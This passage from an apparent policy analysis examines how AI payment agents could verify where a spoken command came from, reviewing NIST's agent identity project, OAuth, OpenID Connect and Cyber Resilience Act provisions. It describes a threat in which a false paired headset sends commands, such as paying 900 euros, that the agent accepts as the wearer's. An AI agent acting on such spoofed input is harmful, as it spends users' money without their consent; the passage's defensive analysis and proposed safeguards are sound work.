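In the United States, NIST has begun to examine how companies should identify agents and control their access. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, outline a possible project to demonstrate this with existing standards. They are also interested in recording where user prompts and other inputs came from, so that a system can consider this before an agent acts. This is close to command provenance, although they do not say whether the record should trace a command back to a microphone or headset. They invite suggestions on how to link an agent's actions to a person's approval.

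The February paper is a non-binding draft about agents used inside companies. Later work may cover agents used by individuals, but the wearer's payment agent is outside the initial scope. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of them and now takes comments continuously, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI".) In November 2026 the demonstration project was still only planned, and its main result would be a practical guide rather than binding rules.

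Booth and colleagues intend to build on standards such as these:

| Standard | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Gives an application limited access to a user's account | In use |
| OAuth 2.1, also from the IETF | Updates OAuth 2.0 | Draft, but agent software already follows it |
| OpenID Connect, from the OpenID Foundation | Passes on information about a user's login | In use |
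| Model Context Protocol | Connects agents to tools and data | In use |
| SPIFFE | Gives running programs a cryptographic identity | In use |

The FIDO Alliance's passkeys are also in use, while its work on payments by agents is at an earlier stage.

With OAuth, the wearer logs in to the bank and approves the agent's access. The bank's login server then issues a token, which the agent presents with each request. The token shows that the wearer granted this access, perhaps weeks ago, but not that the wearer gave today's command to pay Lee.

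OAuth Token Exchange, which the IETF published in 2020, allows a token to name both the wearer and the agent acting for them, and to list earlier agents in a chain. This resembles the record of who quotes whom that Lampson and colleagues proposed. OpenID Connect can report when the wearer logged in and by what method, such as a fingerprint. But both describe only the login and the delegation that followed. If a false headset gives a command an hour later, the token still correctly names the wearer and the agent, but it doesn't show that the command came from the false headset.

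### Passing on evidence about the accessory

Nothing in these rules and standards expressly requires a phone to tell an agent which headset a command came through, or how well the phone authenticated it. A few provisions of the Cyber Resilience Act come close:

- A product has to report possible unauthorised access, but the Act does not specify to whom. A spoken "New device paired" might be enough, even though the agent would never receive it.
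- A product has to record relevant internal activity, including access to its functions. The record can stay inside the product, and the user can turn it off.
- A product has to protect the integrity of commands. This covers alteration of the words "pay Lee's invoice", but it does not clearly cover the loss of information about where they came from.

Each manufacturer is also mainly responsible for its own product. The earbuds could protect the wearer's words until they reach the phone, and the phone could pass them on unchanged. Every company would have done what the Act expressly requires, but the agent would still receive the words labelled only as the user's.

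The developer of an agent may still have to consider the problem, because the Act's risk assessment covers foreseeable use, which includes people giving commands to a payment agent through earbuds. If the phone does not report a weak link or an unfamiliar headset, the developer cannot detect it, but can still require approval on the phone's screen before the agent sends 900 euros.

Phone makers could supply the missing information without a new law. A standard could define a short record, sent with each spoken command, that describes the accessory and its connection. The bodies writing standards for the Cyber Resilience Act still have time to include such a record, and NIST could test the idea in its planned project.
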